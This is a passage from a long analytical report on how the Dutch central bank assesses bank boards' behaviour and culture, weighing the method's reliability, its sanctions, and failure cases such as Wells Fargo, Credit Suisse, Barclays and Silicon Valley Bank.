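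Assessors usually collect some minutes from before the bank knew of the inspection, when nobody was staging meetings for observers. They can check whether subjects that appeared every month disappeared from the agenda of the observed meeting, and whether the board sent proposals back at earlier meetings. But minutes tend to record decisions more fully than the discussion that led to them, and may leave out many of the short questions that The Conversation describes. The assessors can estimate how much is missing by comparing the bank's minutes of the observed meeting with their own notes. If the minutes include only one of the six objections in the example, the lack of objections in last year's minutes is very weak evidence that nobody objected.

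The team can also observe committee meetings. DNB found that most boards had set up finance and risk committees after the crisis, and that these committees had complex discussions too. If the chief risk officer won an argument there, observers at the full board would see only a quick approval. Committee discussions are more technical and harder to follow, so the team may need a colleague who knows the bank's finances. Directors who find observers in every committee may also move their arguments into private conversations, which the rest of the board cannot hear.

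The people who prepare the board's papers often know which items were withdrawn and who asked for softer wording. Conley and colleagues suggest checking observations against interviews with staff lower in the hierarchy. They know only part of the story, and some have grudges. They also take a risk by talking, since a chief executive can easily guess which of three people told the supervisor about a deleted paragraph. Assessors would have to interview enough people to hide the source, including some who had nothing to do with the board paper.

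One banker wanted to go much further and give supervisors three months inside a bank with no instructions. With two assessors, a single inspection would take six person-months. Ten such inspections a year would take half the working time of a ten-person team, not counting time spent reading documents and writing reports.

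## From findings to a rating, and from a rating to change

By the time the assessors leave a bank, they have read the minutes and papers on one key strategic decision, such as an acquisition, and reconstructed how the board made it. They have interviewed executives, non-executives and some staff, and may have surveyed employees at every level. Each director has also had to fill in a self-assessment, though DNB reports that some board members have pointed to their curriculum vitae instead, or written back that they did not understand the questions. The team then has to turn this material into a judgement that the supervisor can defend and the bank can act on.

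### Five steps to a judgement

DNB moves from individual views to a shared one in five steps:

1. Individual sorting: each interviewer groups findings under decision-making, leadership, communication and group dynamics, picks out behaviour that recurs, and classes it as a strength or a risk.
2. Team sorting: the inspectors compare their views, agree on the patterns and their priority, and look for what explains them.
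3. Peer challenge: colleagues from outside the inspection question the findings. They include DNB's ordinary supervisors and staff of the AFM, the Netherlands' other financial supervisor.
4. Final judgement: the team rates the board's behaviour and culture red, orange or green.
5. Second challenge: outside colleagues question the final judgement as well.

The order is meant to limit bias. DNB accepts that supervisors' professions, families and ages affect how they interpret what they see, so it asks them to explain their positions before the group debates them, state their facts and assumptions, and invite people with different backgrounds to the challenge sessions.

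During team sorting, DNB accepts a conclusion only if several instruments give matching results, which researchers call triangulation. This protects a bank from an assessor who builds a theory on one sharp remark, but it can be hard to apply because results can contradict each other and still support the same explanation. If directors agree in meetings but keep their doubts private, for example, the minutes will show unanimity and the interviews will show dissent. So the team has to ask whether the results fit the same explanation, which leaves more room for judgement than asking whether they match.

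The instruments are also less independent than the rule requires. The same directors complete the self-assessment and sit for the interviews, so a board can give the same flattering account of itself in both. DNB uses themes from the self-assessments to choose interview questions, so an early misreading can affect the interviews.

The rule can also exclude true findings. One risk officer might report that somebody deleted a warning from a board paper, and neither a staff survey nor an observed meeting is likely to confirm it. A sensible team would leave the officer's report out of its conclusions but ask for earlier drafts of the paper.

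### Would another team agree?

DNB's account of these steps includes no figures on how often two assessors, working separately, reach the same judgement. Conley and colleagues, who did not set out to test the method, give none either. They learned that DNB used a metric in an early pilot but abandoned it after its staff concluded that judging culture always depends on broad principles and that measurable variables would probably lead to box-ticking. Some bankers disagreed. One said his bank tracked its culture with surveys and other tools and could use them to predict problems.

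DNB could measure agreement between assessors without reducing culture to a score. Suppose two teams separately rate the same 20 boards, and each rates four red, twelve orange and four green. They give the same colour to 14 boards, or 70%. Assigning those colours at random would produce 44% agreement on average (0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2²), mostly because both teams use orange so often. The usual correction divides the agreement beyond chance (70 − 44 = 26 points) by the maximum possible (100 − 44 = 56 points). The result is 0.46, which puts the teams slightly less than halfway between chance and full agreement.

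Peer challenge cannot replace such a test. The challengers hear the evidence after the team has sorted it into patterns and risks, so they can spot a weak argument but are unlikely to notice a remark the team left out. Colleagues who supervise the same kind of firm may also share the team's assumptions.

One of DNB's examples shows how much depends on interpretation. The directors of one board kept using the word "respect", so the assessors asked each of them what it meant. The assessors concluded that the directors were still getting to know each other, and rated the board's gentle manners as a risk because they hindered plain criticism. Another assessor might have concluded that the board had learned to disagree politely. The follow-up question was useful, but only evidence of how the board handled actual disagreements could show which interpretation was right.

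DNB analyses interview minutes verbatim, so it could give the raw notes, without the team's conclusions, to an assessor who had no part in the inspection and ask for a separate rating. If each check took three days, checking ten inspections a year would take thirty working days. Comparing the two ratings would help DNB learn whether different assessors apply its colour ratings in the same way. It would not show whether either rating was right, and it would miss errors in the interviews themselves.

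### What the colours mean

Each colour comes with a timetable and a way for the supervisor to behave. The table paraphrases the scheme in DNB's book.

| Colour | Need for change | Supervisor's attitude | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | At short notice | Healthy suspicion | Takes formal action, sets clear limits, and raises pressure, with force if necessary |
| Orange | In the medium term | Educate and direct | Explains what it expects, confronts the board about the risks and acknowledges its strengths |
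| Green | None in the medium term | Trust | Confirms the strengths and makes arrangements to keep them |

The line between red and orange is unclear because DNB uses two different tests, the board's insight and the damage already done. It gives a red rating when a board cannot question its own beliefs and does not recognise that its behaviour is risky. But it also writes that the risks at an orange institution have usually not yet turned into major financial problems, because otherwise the institution would be red.

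The property lender described earlier, with its successful chief executive and silent colleagues, shows how the tests can conflict. The bank has lost no money, which suggests an orange rating. But if its directors sincerely believe that their silence shows trust in a talented leader, they fail the insight test, which suggests red. DNB makes the choice harder by noting that orange boards may have blind spots too. The rating matters because an orange board gets a conversation about its assumptions, while a red one gets formal demands. If losses can turn a board red, they also make it harder to check whether ratings predict failure.

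Under the insight test, DNB attributes a failure to recognise risky behaviour to a blind spot or to resistance. But a board can also reject a finding because the finding is wrong, and an inspection team that has spent weeks on its theory is badly placed to tell the difference. It would be fairer to let the bank reply in writing and have the peer challengers, who did not write the findings, judge the reply before the team decides on a red rating.

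### How DNB tries to change a board

DNB uses the rating to get the board to change its behaviour. It prefers to do this through what it calls a "challenging dialogue", in which supervisors tell the board what they saw, what risks follow and what they expect, and question the beliefs behind the behaviour. DNB relies less on letters and reports because, following the management scholar John Kotter, it thinks people are more likely to change when they see and feel a problem than when they read an analysis of it.

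DNB also draws on the organisational learning scholars Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who found that people's beliefs about their own conduct often bear little resemblance to what they do. A board that misjudges its own conduct in this way may correct its actions without questioning its assumptions. In DNB's example, a board responds to disappointing results by investing in other portfolios while keeping its business model. DNB's supervisors would want the board to ask whether that model still works.

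Two banks in DNB's 2023 review show why the supervisor needs an explanation as well as a rating. Both made decisions slowly, failed to act properly on integrity failings that DNB had identified, and involved risk and compliance staff too little in key decisions. Both also had rival groups of directors. At one bank, the groups disagreed about the bank's purpose, and so about how much weight the business should have against the control functions. At the other, they disagreed about whether long-serving loyalists or newcomers should lead the bank into its new strategy. A demand for faster decisions would not have resolved either disagreement, and different people needed to talk to each other at each bank.

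DNB lets the bank work out its own remedy unless the risks are serious and immediate. It expects the bank to take several kinds of measures at once, because people learn from consequences, from watching others and from reasoning, and it thinks changing bonuses alone will achieve less. It also expects old habits to return, so it keeps monitoring after the first improvements.

When a board will not see the problem, DNB switches to what it calls intrusive supervision, which gives learning almost no priority. The supervisor presses the bank to act within a short time, whether or not the directors accept the diagnosis. This can change procedures quickly, but by DNB's reasoning it is unlikely to change beliefs, so a red board that complies may still need the slower conversation afterwards.

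DNB influences banks mostly by going back to them. Its staff told Conley and colleagues that they can challenge a bank, monitor it, return for more interviews and pass their risk assessments to its regular supervisors, and that the bank eventually realises DNB is serious. The researchers also heard about three cases. In one, a board member was openly angry about a report, but two years later the bank had made the proposed changes. In another, a follow-up found little change and lasting resentment. In the third, DNB persuaded a chief executive to leave, and he later thanked the supervisors because he had known he was wrong for the job and had not found a graceful way out. Outsiders cannot check these anonymous stories, but they are somewhat more credible because they include a failure.

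### Too weak or too strong?

Bankers disagree sharply about whether DNB has enough power to make this work. Some told Conley and colleagues that the method is toothless because no strong sanction follows a bad assessment. An executive at a large bank who supported the programme said that DNB should first try to convince managers and then remove those who would not or could not change. He suspected that most of his peers disliked the idea. Another member of the banking community wanted DNB to tie its culture findings openly to the fit and proper test, because that was where the "real power" lay.

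More of the bankers feared that DNB was already doing this quietly. DNB's staff consistently denied any direct connection, though some conceded that concerns might carry over when they shared information with a bank's regular supervisors, as they routinely do. One said that an assessment could in principle trigger a new test of a director but that this had never happened. Conley and colleagues call the bankers' belief a misperception.

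The bankers' fear is still reasonable. Some assessments have led to the dismissal of board members, and the chief executive who left did so at DNB's urging, even if nobody used the formal test to remove them. Steven Maijoor, DNB's head of supervision, told Starling Insights that he had seen a few changes in key positions transform an institution. He called this a lever for supervisors and said DNB takes the test very seriously. He did not say that culture findings feed into the test, but directors who hear him describe appointments as a lever will not find the staff's denial very reassuring.

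A lawyer who has advised many boards thinks this fear is what makes the programme work. The lawyer credits the programme with making supervisory boards ask tougher questions and look harder at how executives make decisions, but thinks people rarely change without the threat of a sanction. Conley and colleagues summarise the lawyer as saying that virtually none of the improvement would have happened without the perceived link to the test. The lawyer put it more mildly, saying that without sanctions "probably a lot less would have changed". This is one adviser's impression, and the advisers in the study had not been through an assessment themselves. The view is still plausible, because directors lose their jobs if they fail the test but face no immediate consequence for ignoring a psychologist's advice.

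If the lawyer is right, DNB faces a trade-off, because directors who fear for their posts have a reason to change but also a reason to hide what the assessors need to see, such as the disagreements that some boards settle before an observed meeting. Conley and colleagues wonder whether trust would grow faster if DNB could assure bankers more firmly that findings will not be used in the test. They doubt that any supervisor could fully promise this, since an assessor who found a director seriously unfit could hardly keep quiet.

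DNB could at least replace the rumour with a published rule. It might state that it will use a culture finding to reopen a director's approval only in defined cases, such as deliberately misleading the assessors or refusing to act on a red rating, and that the director will see the evidence first. Directors would still be careful, but they would know that they could not lose their posts for admitting to an ordinary quarrel. Bankers who think the method lacks force would know what the sanction was. The rule would also partly answer the complaint that DNB enforces unwritten norms.

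Some advisers worry that DNB's power may also lead boards to stop thinking for themselves and wait for DNB to tell them what a good culture is. The bankers did not see this happening. Several said they would take culture seriously with or without DNB, which is encouraging, though chief executives could be expected to say so.

### What the assessments found up to 2015

By 2015, more than half of the boards that DNB had assessed showed serious cultural problems. Directors generally paid little attention to their own behaviour or to how the group affected their results. Some boards had departed from their strategy, made risky decisions and lost money.

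The proportion is hard to interpret because DNB's summary of results does not break it down by colour. Conley and colleagues interviewed the staff and concluded that most inspections had been relatively uneventful and that few had uncovered serious problems requiring major remedies. The two accounts may be compatible if most of the troubled boards were orange, with serious risks but no emergency. DNB and the researchers may also mean different things by "serious", which is another reason to want figures on how assessors use the colours.

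DNB also listed improvements. It saw supervisory boards intervene more directly when a management board worked badly, and banks involve their control functions earlier in decisions. More boards treated culture as their own responsibility instead of leaving it to the personnel department. A joint review with the AFM in 2014 found staff at all levels highly motivated to change, although institutions had not made clear which of their many changes took priority. These are DNB's own observations of firms that knew what it wanted to see, and it does not compare those firms with ones it had not assessed.

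### The 2023 review

DNB's 2023 review covers only 19 banks, nine of them non-Dutch. Each bank therefore accounts for about five percentage points, and "half" means nine or ten banks.

| Finding | Share of the 19 banks |
|---|---|
| Deliberately worked to improve how they take decisions | Majority |
| Still had problems with the quality of board decisions and the supervisory board's role | Half |
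| Had an overly positive view of their own risk culture | Half |
| Had low cohesion, with directors who felt little connection to each other | Over half |
| Had leaders who struggled to handle disagreement or conflict | Almost a third |

Decision-making improved in fairly concrete ways that an outsider can check in the files. Boards spent more time on preparation, received better information earlier, and explicitly recorded the opinions of the control functions. Yet at about half of the banks, the control functions still joined the process too late or had too little say, so better records did not always mean that decisions were challenged more effectively.

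Leaders at one over-optimistic bank thought themselves "invincible" at managing risk and saw little left to improve. DNB found even less critical discussion at banks with such a positive self-image than at the others. Another bank had put risk management high on its agenda, but its leaders celebrated only commercial successes and took no notice when staff turned down business that was too risky. Employees concluded that commercial success mattered more. DNB's description of these banks as "overly positive" depends on it having judged their cultures correctly. But if that judgment is even roughly right, a supervisor that relies on banks to assess themselves will miss the problem at many of the banks where it is worst.

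These shares do not describe banks in general, because existing concerns had prompted most of the examinations. They also cannot show a trend from the earlier results, because the assessments up to 2015 included insurers, pension funds and trust offices. In a news item about the review, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB) quotes its two researchers as saying that their long-term study allows comparisons over several years, but the review is more cautious about comparisons. Both researchers have since left DNB, so a future comparison will also depend on new people judging boards as their predecessors did.

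DNB has better evidence of change from banks that it examined more than once. It describes two of them, Bank A and Bank B. Leaders at both rushed into action and blamed the banks' problems on outside causes. DNB told them to set a better example, invite criticism from employees and look for root causes before choosing solutions. Bank A later held sessions in which its boards discussed their own part in its problems, and it worked to make it safer for people to speak up in its teams. Bank B became more aware of the harm that hasty action does and tried to spend more time on causes.

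The old habits partly persisted. Bank A still acted quickly under a heavy workload, and its people felt that the supervisor misunderstood them. Leaders at Bank B still talked mainly about tasks and left little room to discuss how people worked together. This mixed account is more believable than a report of complete success, but the supervisor that gave the advice also judged whether it had worked.

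Even if the improvement at these banks was real, DNB did not necessarily cause it. If a supervisor steps in when a board is at its worst, the board will often look better on the next visit even without help, because an unusually bad period has passed. DNB returned to these banks because its concerns persisted, which may have had the opposite effect by leaving out banks that had recovered quickly. Both banks also changed their leaders and structures over the period, and DNB notes that public expectations of banks had risen. Any of these could explain part of the change.

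### What a satisfied board can show

DNB's evidence that the method works includes the consultancy evaluation it commissioned, which drew partly on the views of directors at nine institutions. The consultancy found the supervisors professional and respectful and the method original and effective, and it concluded that the method "guarantees concrete conclusions and recommendations". According to DNB, the experts were unanimous in their appreciation.

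This evidence is useful on some points, because an assessment that bankers find amateurish will not persuade them, and assessors who insult directors will get fewer honest answers. But a concrete recommendation can still be wrong, and a director's opinion that a method is effective is not a measurement of its effect on the board. People who need DNB's approval for their posts also have a reason to be polite about DNB.

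Directors may even be more satisfied with an assessment that failed than with one that worked. If the assessors miss a serious problem, the board gets a pleasant report and will probably think well of the supervisor, but if they find the problem and force a change, the directors may resent them for years. One banker told Conley and colleagues that the supervisors had found his bank's culture to be fine, so there was no reason to ask questions. Another disliked the remarks about his leadership style but still found them very useful. The researchers also note that some of the bankers who declined an interview may have had assessments that were unpleasant but worked.

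For stronger evidence, DNB would need to compare similar banks with and without an assessment. It can inspect only about ten firms a year, so some have to wait anyway. Leaving out emergencies, it could choose at random which banks with similar levels of concern go first. A year later, assessors who did not know the order could compare minutes from both groups, looking for proposals that the board changed after an objection. Ten banks in each group would be too few to detect a small effect, and DNB might still be unsure after several years, but it would learn more than it can by asking directors whether they appreciated the assessment.

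## What supervisors knew about culture before banks failed

Until DNB runs such a comparison, the best evidence on whether culture findings give early warning comes from banks that got into serious trouble. After a large failure or scandal, supervisors and parliaments often review what the supervisor knew and publish details that would otherwise stay confidential. Readers can then check what the supervisor had recorded about the bank's culture or governance, how long before the trouble became public it did so, and how it responded.

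A supervisor has failed to detect a problem if it never reaches a finding that describes the problem, even if it holds the evidence. If it reaches the finding but then does too little or waits too long, it has failed to act. Anyone who commissions a culture assessment should distinguish these two failures, because an assessment can help a supervisor detect problems but cannot make it act on them.

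The American, British and Swiss supervisors in the cases below formed their view of culture from ordinary inspections, complaints and dealings with executives, whereas DNB sends psychologists to study boards. Their record is good evidence of how well supervisors notice culture through ordinary work, but only weak evidence about DNB's method. The Dutch cases would be a better test of that method.

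### Wells Fargo and the 700 complaints

Branch staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened deposit and credit card accounts that customers had not asked for, and moved customers' money into some of them. They were under extreme pressure to meet sales goals. The bank wanted to sell each household eight financial products, a target it called "Going for Gr-Eight". The bank survived the scandal, which led to $185 million in penalties in September 2016.

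The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which examines national banks in the United States, supervised Wells Fargo. The main sources on what the agency knew are its internal report, *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), and an audit by the Treasury's inspector general, *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020).

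The OCC had early evidence of sales misconduct at Wells Fargo. In December 2009 one of its examiners read a report on EthicsLine, the bank's internal line for reporting misconduct, which listed 521 complaints about sales violations so far that year. On 13 January 2010 examiners asked the head of the branch business about some 700 whistleblower complaints that staff were gaming the bonus scheme. She replied that the number was high mainly because the culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated and dealt with. Examiners told Treasury OIG that the executives' explanations had seemed reasonable and unrehearsed.

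Her answer could have been true, since many complaints may mean that staff trust the line, but they may also mean that many of their colleagues are cheating. An assessor using the FSB's signs of a sound culture, which include employees who can voice discomfort, might even have counted the 700 complaints in the bank's favour. Examiners could have settled the matter by checking the accounts behind a few dozen of the complaints. In July 2010 the OCC reviewed 14 EthicsLine cases, but it drew them from every type of complaint, so only some can have been about sales. It found no fault with how the bank had handled them.

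Two months later the examiners attributed the complaints to the incentives for selling more products, and wrote that they knew of "no assessment of the risks and controls" attached to the goal of eight products per household. The OCC then planned a 66-day review of pay below executive level for July 2011. Its managers cut this to a 20-day look at how the bank's own auditors covered pay, and the resulting letter to the bank contained no conclusions about pay.

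In March 2010 the OCC had also issued a formal finding that the bank needed a proper system for handling complaints. It closed the finding in October 2013, the same month the *Los Angeles Times* published its first article on the sales practices. According to Treasury OIG, the OCC closed it because the bank had met the most significant requirements as originally written. But the OCC's own reviewers wrote that the team had closed the finding before the bank had fully corrected the problem.

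The OCC's letters to the bank in January 2014 show that its view was still confused. On 7 January it told the bank that it had found nothing in the branch pay scheme that would encourage aggressive selling, although its examiners had studied the scheme only at a high level and had not tested any of the allegations. Nine days later it sent the results of a review begun in 2011, which concluded that the bank ran a high risk of unfair or deceptive practices and had no effective programme to control them.

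That same month, executives told the examiners that the bank had dismissed 30 employees. The examiners thought this insignificant in a bank of about 200,000 people. But the 30 were only those caught in one investigation, and most of the 200,000 did not sell accounts in branches. By the end of the bank's investigations that year, 230 people had been dismissed or had resigned, which the examiners did not learn until May 2015. In charges against former executives in 2020, the OCC alleged that the real number had been between 1,000 and 2,000 a year.

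The OCC made its first written finding about culture in June 2015, when it criticised an inappropriate "tone at the top". By then, five and a half years had passed since its examiner read the complaints report, 20 months since the first newspaper article, and a month since the city of Los Angeles sued the bank. The OCC's own rules required it to send the letter to the board or a board committee, but it sent it only to the chairman, who was also the chief executive.

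For most of this period the OCC failed to detect the problem, although it had the evidence and had written down the right question. Its examiners gave the inspector general several reasons. They set their inspection plans 6 to 18 months ahead and found them hard to change. They were short of staff and busy with two high-profile orders against the bank, on money laundering and mortgage foreclosures. The bank had a solid reputation, and the examiners considered deposit accounts low risk because they did not think such accounts caused banks to fail.

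The examiners were right that fake accounts were unlikely to make Wells Fargo fail, but a culture finding does not have to concern the largest risk on the balance sheet. Since 2005 the board had received regular reports in which sales violations were the largest category of internal complaints. If directors can read such reports for years without asking whether the sales target is the cause, a supervisor has reason to doubt that they would respond well to bad news about loans.

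A team using DNB's method might have chosen the sales target as the key decision to examine and asked who had ever objected to it. But the team would have met the same persuasive executives. Wells Fargo later admitted that some leaders of its branch business gave the OCC information in 2015 that played down the sales pressure and the scale of the problem. The assessors would probably have learned more from DNB's surveys of staff at every level than from interviews with executives.

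### Credit Suisse and the limits of intervention

In March 2023, clients were withdrawing money from Credit Suisse so fast that the bank faced insolvency, although it met its capital and liquidity requirements throughout. On 19 March the authorities announced that its rival UBS would take it over. The main source on the case is FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), in which the Swiss financial supervisor examines its own work as well as the bank's collapse.

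FINMA had been bringing enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2011. In autumn 2018, after cases linked to bribery scandals abroad, it found that the bank's controls against money laundering did not match its appetite for risk. FINMA ordered closer supervision by the board to promote a proper compliance culture and required an independent company to monitor the changes. In 2020 it moved the bank into the strictest of its four supervisory categories.

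In March 2021 the bank closed four funds linked to the finance company Greensill, in which its clients had invested about $10 billion. It also lost about $5 billion when the investment firm Archegos collapsed. António Horta-Osório took over as chairman the following month. FINMA told him that the bank had a problematic risk culture, lacked "tone from the top" and had business divisions that did not take responsibility for their own risks, and it urged him to make lasting improvements. This was 23 months before the bank collapsed, and FINMA had issued its order on compliance culture four and a half years before the collapse.

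FINMA responded to its findings by temporarily banning new business that would add risk or complexity in two divisions, demanding extra capital and suspending some bonuses. It wrote to the chairman that it doubted the executives could manage the bank in difficult situations. By the last quarter of 2022, 11 of the 13 members of the executive board were new. Horta-Osório announced that every employee was first a risk manager and encouraged staff to speak up, but he resigned in January 2022 after an internal investigation.

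FINMA concluded that the staff changes had not lastingly improved the culture. This fits DNB's 2023 review, which found that supervisory boards often tried to end a conflict among executives by replacing one or two of them, and that in most cases the same problems came back because the remaining directors felt absolved and the group's habits stayed the same. Credit Suisse replaced nearly everyone, which ought to have broken the old habits, but new directors need time to learn how a bank works. The bank changed its chief executive twice and its chairman twice between 2020 and 2022, and FINMA notes that both boards at times lost know-how.

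FINMA said it lacked the powers it needed. It could not fine the bank, could not routinely publish its proceedings, and had no regime that made named senior managers accountable for particular risks. FINMA had an obvious interest in this explanation, since a major bank had just collapsed under its supervision. The parliamentary committee that investigated the collapse blamed years of mismanagement at the bank, but it also criticised FINMA for relaxing capital requirements and regretted that its supervision had not been effective (summarised in Swiss Parliament, 2024). In its reply, FINMA (2024) stressed that the committee had judged its enforcement lawful and mostly appropriate.

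More powers might have helped supervisors, but they would not have been enough alone. The OCC had the power to fine Wells Fargo but did so only after seven years. Credit Suisse's attitude also mattered. Swissinfo's *Parliamentary inquiry on Credit Suisse collapse blames mismanagement* reports that the committee found the bank's leaders reluctant to accept FINMA's many interventions. A fine may frighten directors who fear for their bonuses, but FINMA had already taken action that affected bonuses.

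The form of FINMA's interventions may have been part of the problem by encouraging quick fixes, as DNB admits its own demands can. Between 2018 and 2022, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews and recorded 382 points that required action, 113 of which it classed as high-risk or critical. A management team that has to close more than one point a week can easily come to treat supervision as a list to work through.

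FINMA also admits that its early rulings dealt only with the part of the bank at fault. Later, as part of its Greensill ruling, it ordered a statement of responsibilities for about 600 senior managers across the bank. It did not conclude the Greensill case until December 2022, three months before the collapse. FINMA had recognised a bank-wide cultural problem well before it imposed a bank-wide remedy.

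FINMA's warnings had some effect. In summer 2022 it asked the bank to prepare for a crisis, including the sale of parts of the business and later of the whole bank. FINMA also prepared a restructuring itself, so the authorities had an alternative ready when they chose the takeover. It is unclear how much the culture findings contributed to these preparations, because FINMA was also reacting to the bank's losses.

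### Barclays and the letter to its chairman

The British bank Barclays caused the first of the Libor scandals. On 27 June 2012 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the British supervisor, published its notice on how the bank had manipulated the interest rate. The FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, had already complained about the bank's approach to rules and regulation in a letter to its chairman, Marcus Agius, on 10 April 2012. The CFO's *FSA cites tax and accounting in Barclays concern* (2012) reports that Turner's examples came from tax and accounting.

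The letter followed a Barclays board meeting in February 2012 that involved Andrew Bailey, who ran the FSA's supervision of banks' soundness. In July, Bailey told a parliamentary committee that his colleagues had often used the words "a culture of gaming and gaming us" about Barclays. Turner said a sequence of events over the years had given the FSA an impression of a bank "trying it on", according to ForexLive. Documents the FSA published alongside the hearing confirm that it already held this view, at least in the months before June.

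Still, the letter was a weak warning. The FSA sent it only 78 days before the notice and must already have been investigating the bank's Libor submissions, since it could hardly have prepared such a notice in eleven weeks. The letter came before the publicity but long after the misconduct, and none of Turner's examples pointed to the staff who submitted the rates.

The FSA had received better evidence in March and April 2008, when Barclays telephoned it about Libor. When the FSA later reviewed its files, these calls were among the clearest indications it found about a particular firm. It concluded that it should have considered that banks were probably "lowballing", or submitting rates below what they expected to pay so that they would look healthier in the crisis. The FSA attributed its failure to detect the problem in 2008 to a narrow focus, because it was busy keeping banks from failing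 and did not regulate Libor submissions.

Anthony Salz, a lawyer whom Barclays appointed in July 2012 to review its business practices, published his findings in April 2013. UNSW's *Independent Review Released About Barclays' Business Practices* summarises them. Salz found that by the time of the financial crisis the bank had no common purpose or set of values, that its controls were too weak, and that it rewarded financial results at the expense of other behaviour. His review came after the scandal, so it could not have warned supervisors about the culture it described.

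One part of Barclays had a written assessment of its culture before June 2012. To reassure American regulators about its US wealth management business, the bank had hired a consultancy to examine how the "tone at the top" affected that unit. According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which succeeded the FSA as the regulator of firms' conduct, a senior manager received the 29-page report in hard copy on 30 March 2012, eleven days before Turner's letter. The report concerned a different business and would not have exposed the Libor manipulation, but it shows that a bank can have an unpublished assessment of its culture while its supervisor is trying to form a view from outside.

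Barclays, Credit Suisse and Wells Fargo were all untruthful with their supervisors, or at least had a supervisor who thought so. FINMA reprimanded Credit Suisse several times between 2014 and 2019 for giving it inadequate information. Supervisors can notice this part of a bank's culture without a psychologist because they experience it directly. A supervisor could keep a dated log of late, incomplete or misleading answers and treat a growing number as a reason for a deeper assessment. The log would miss a bank whose executives are as convincing as Wells Fargo's were in 2010.

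### Silicon Valley Bank and a good rating

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, shortly before Credit Suisse. It had grown quickly, relied heavily on deposits above the insured limit, and failed to manage the ordinary risks of rising interest rates and deposit withdrawals. In the letter introducing its review, the Federal Reserve (2023), the American central bank and the bank's supervisor, put most of the blame on the bank's senior leaders and on a board that did not hold them to account.

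The Federal Reserve was also unusually clear about its own mistakes. Its supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. When they did identify weaknesses, they did not do enough to get the bank to fix them. In its covering letter, the Federal Reserve described their action as not forceful enough.

The governance findings fall somewhere between these two failures. PBS quotes the Federal Reserve admitting that it did not appreciate the seriousness of critical deficiencies in the bank's governance and in its management of liquidity and interest rate risk. The bank therefore "remained well-rated". Supervisors had seen something wrong with how the bank was run but gave it too little weight. An assessment that ends in a colour, like DNB's, can go wrong in the same way if the team describes a board's faults accurately but rates them orange when they are more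 serious than that.

PBS also reports that the Federal Reserve found a cultural problem among its own supervisors, who were unwilling to be hard on the bank's management when they saw problems growing. This is an uncomfortable finding for any authority that wants to judge the culture of others. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended that staff receive guidance on weighing future risks as well as financial indicators. DNB had drawn a similar lesson from the 2008 financial crisis, but such guidance is unlikely to change much if examiners already see a risk and hesitate to confront management.

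### The Dutch banks

The Netherlands should be the hardest test of DNB's method, because four large institutions there got into trouble after the programme began. In 2013 the state nationalised SNS Reaal, a bank and insurer with heavy losses on property loans, and Rabobank paid fines over Libor. In 2018 ING settled a criminal case over weak controls against money laundering, and ABN AMRO settled a similar case in 2021.

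DNB's published accounts do not name the banks it inspected, so they do not show whether it had inspected the culture of any of the four beforehand. The 2023 review describes the banks it covers as mainly those that significantly influence financial stability or pose major risks to it. All four Dutch institutions were large enough to give DNB a strong reason to inspect them, but this does not prove that it did.

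The people Conley and colleagues interviewed in 2016 included the chief executives of two of the three largest Dutch banks (ING, Rabobank and ABN AMRO). At least one of the two therefore ran ING or ABN AMRO, both of which later settled their cases. DNB had probably inspected that bank by then, though the researchers do not say so. If it had, it assessed the bank before the case became public. This would not show that DNB found anything wrong or looked at the part of the bank that checked customers.

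DNB's anonymous examples cannot be reliably matched to ING or ABN AMRO. Two of the banks, for instance, had rival groups of directors and had not acted properly on integrity failings. But nearly half of the banks in the 2023 review were not Dutch, and integrity failings were common enough in European banking that the two could be almost any large institution.

DNB knew about the integrity failings at these two banks before it learned from its culture inspections why the directors were not dealing with them. Inspections used mainly in this way are useful, but they are likely to shorten scandals more often than reveal them.

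Timing limited what any inspection could have achieved at Rabobank and SNS Reaal. Rabobank's staff had been manipulating Libor for years before DNB's specialists began their first inspections in 2010, and SNS Reaal had bought its property lender in 2006. A good inspection in 2011 could have found that directors were unwilling to hear bad news and might have helped them face the losses sooner, but it could not have undone the loans.

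DNB could reduce the uncertainty without publishing its reports. It could state, for each of the four institutions, whether it inspected the culture before the trouble became public, in which year, and whether the rating was red, orange or green. After the Credit Suisse crisis, FINMA published supervisory facts for the first time because it considered the general interest strong enough. DNB would need a legal basis to do the same, and the banks might object, but Rabobank's fines and the nationalisation of SNS Reaal happened 13 years ago.

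### Where the warnings stopped

The table sorts the cases by what the supervisor concluded from its evidence. "Not seen" means that the supervisor reached no finding about culture or governance before the trouble became public, regardless of the evidence it held. "Warned without effect" means that it reached such a finding and the bank still got into trouble.

| Bank | Early evidence the supervisor held | Finding on culture or governance | Trouble became public | Result |
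|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | Telephone calls about Libor, 2008 | Letter to the chairman, April 2012 | June 2012 | Warned without effect, and too late |
| Wells Fargo | Complaints report, December 2009 | "Tone at the top", June 2015 | October 2013 | Not seen |
| Credit Suisse | Enforcement cases from 2011 | Compliance culture, 2018; risk culture, 2021 | Several scandals; collapse in March 2023 | Warned without effect |
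| Silicon Valley Bank | Weaknesses found as the bank grew | Governance deficiencies, which the supervisor underrated | March 2023 | Partly not seen, partly warned without effect |
| SNS Reaal, Rabobank, ING, ABN AMRO | Not in DNB's published accounts | Not in DNB's published accounts | 2013, 2013, 2018, 2021 | Cannot be known from those accounts |

None of the banks belongs in a fourth group, in which the supervisor warned the bank, acted and prevented the trouble. This is expected because the table includes only banks that had scandals.

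Some of these labels are debatable. Barclays could go under "not seen", because Turner's letter did not concern Libor and the FSA had overlooked the calls of 2008. Credit Suisse had so many scandals that whether the warning came before or after depends on the scandal. The 2018 order came before the discovery in 2019 that the bank had spied on its executives, while FINMA's talk with the new chairman came after Greensill and Archegos.

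Even with these doubts, the supervisor in each of the four foreign cases held relevant evidence about culture before the trouble became public. Wells Fargo's supervisor drew no conclusion from it, Silicon Valley Bank's drew too mild a one, and Credit Suisse's drew the right one but could not change the bank. A culture assessment would have been most useful at Wells Fargo, where somebody needed to connect the complaints with the sales target. At Credit Suisse, where the supervisor had already raised 382 points, another report on culture would probably have made little difference.

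### What failed banks cannot tell

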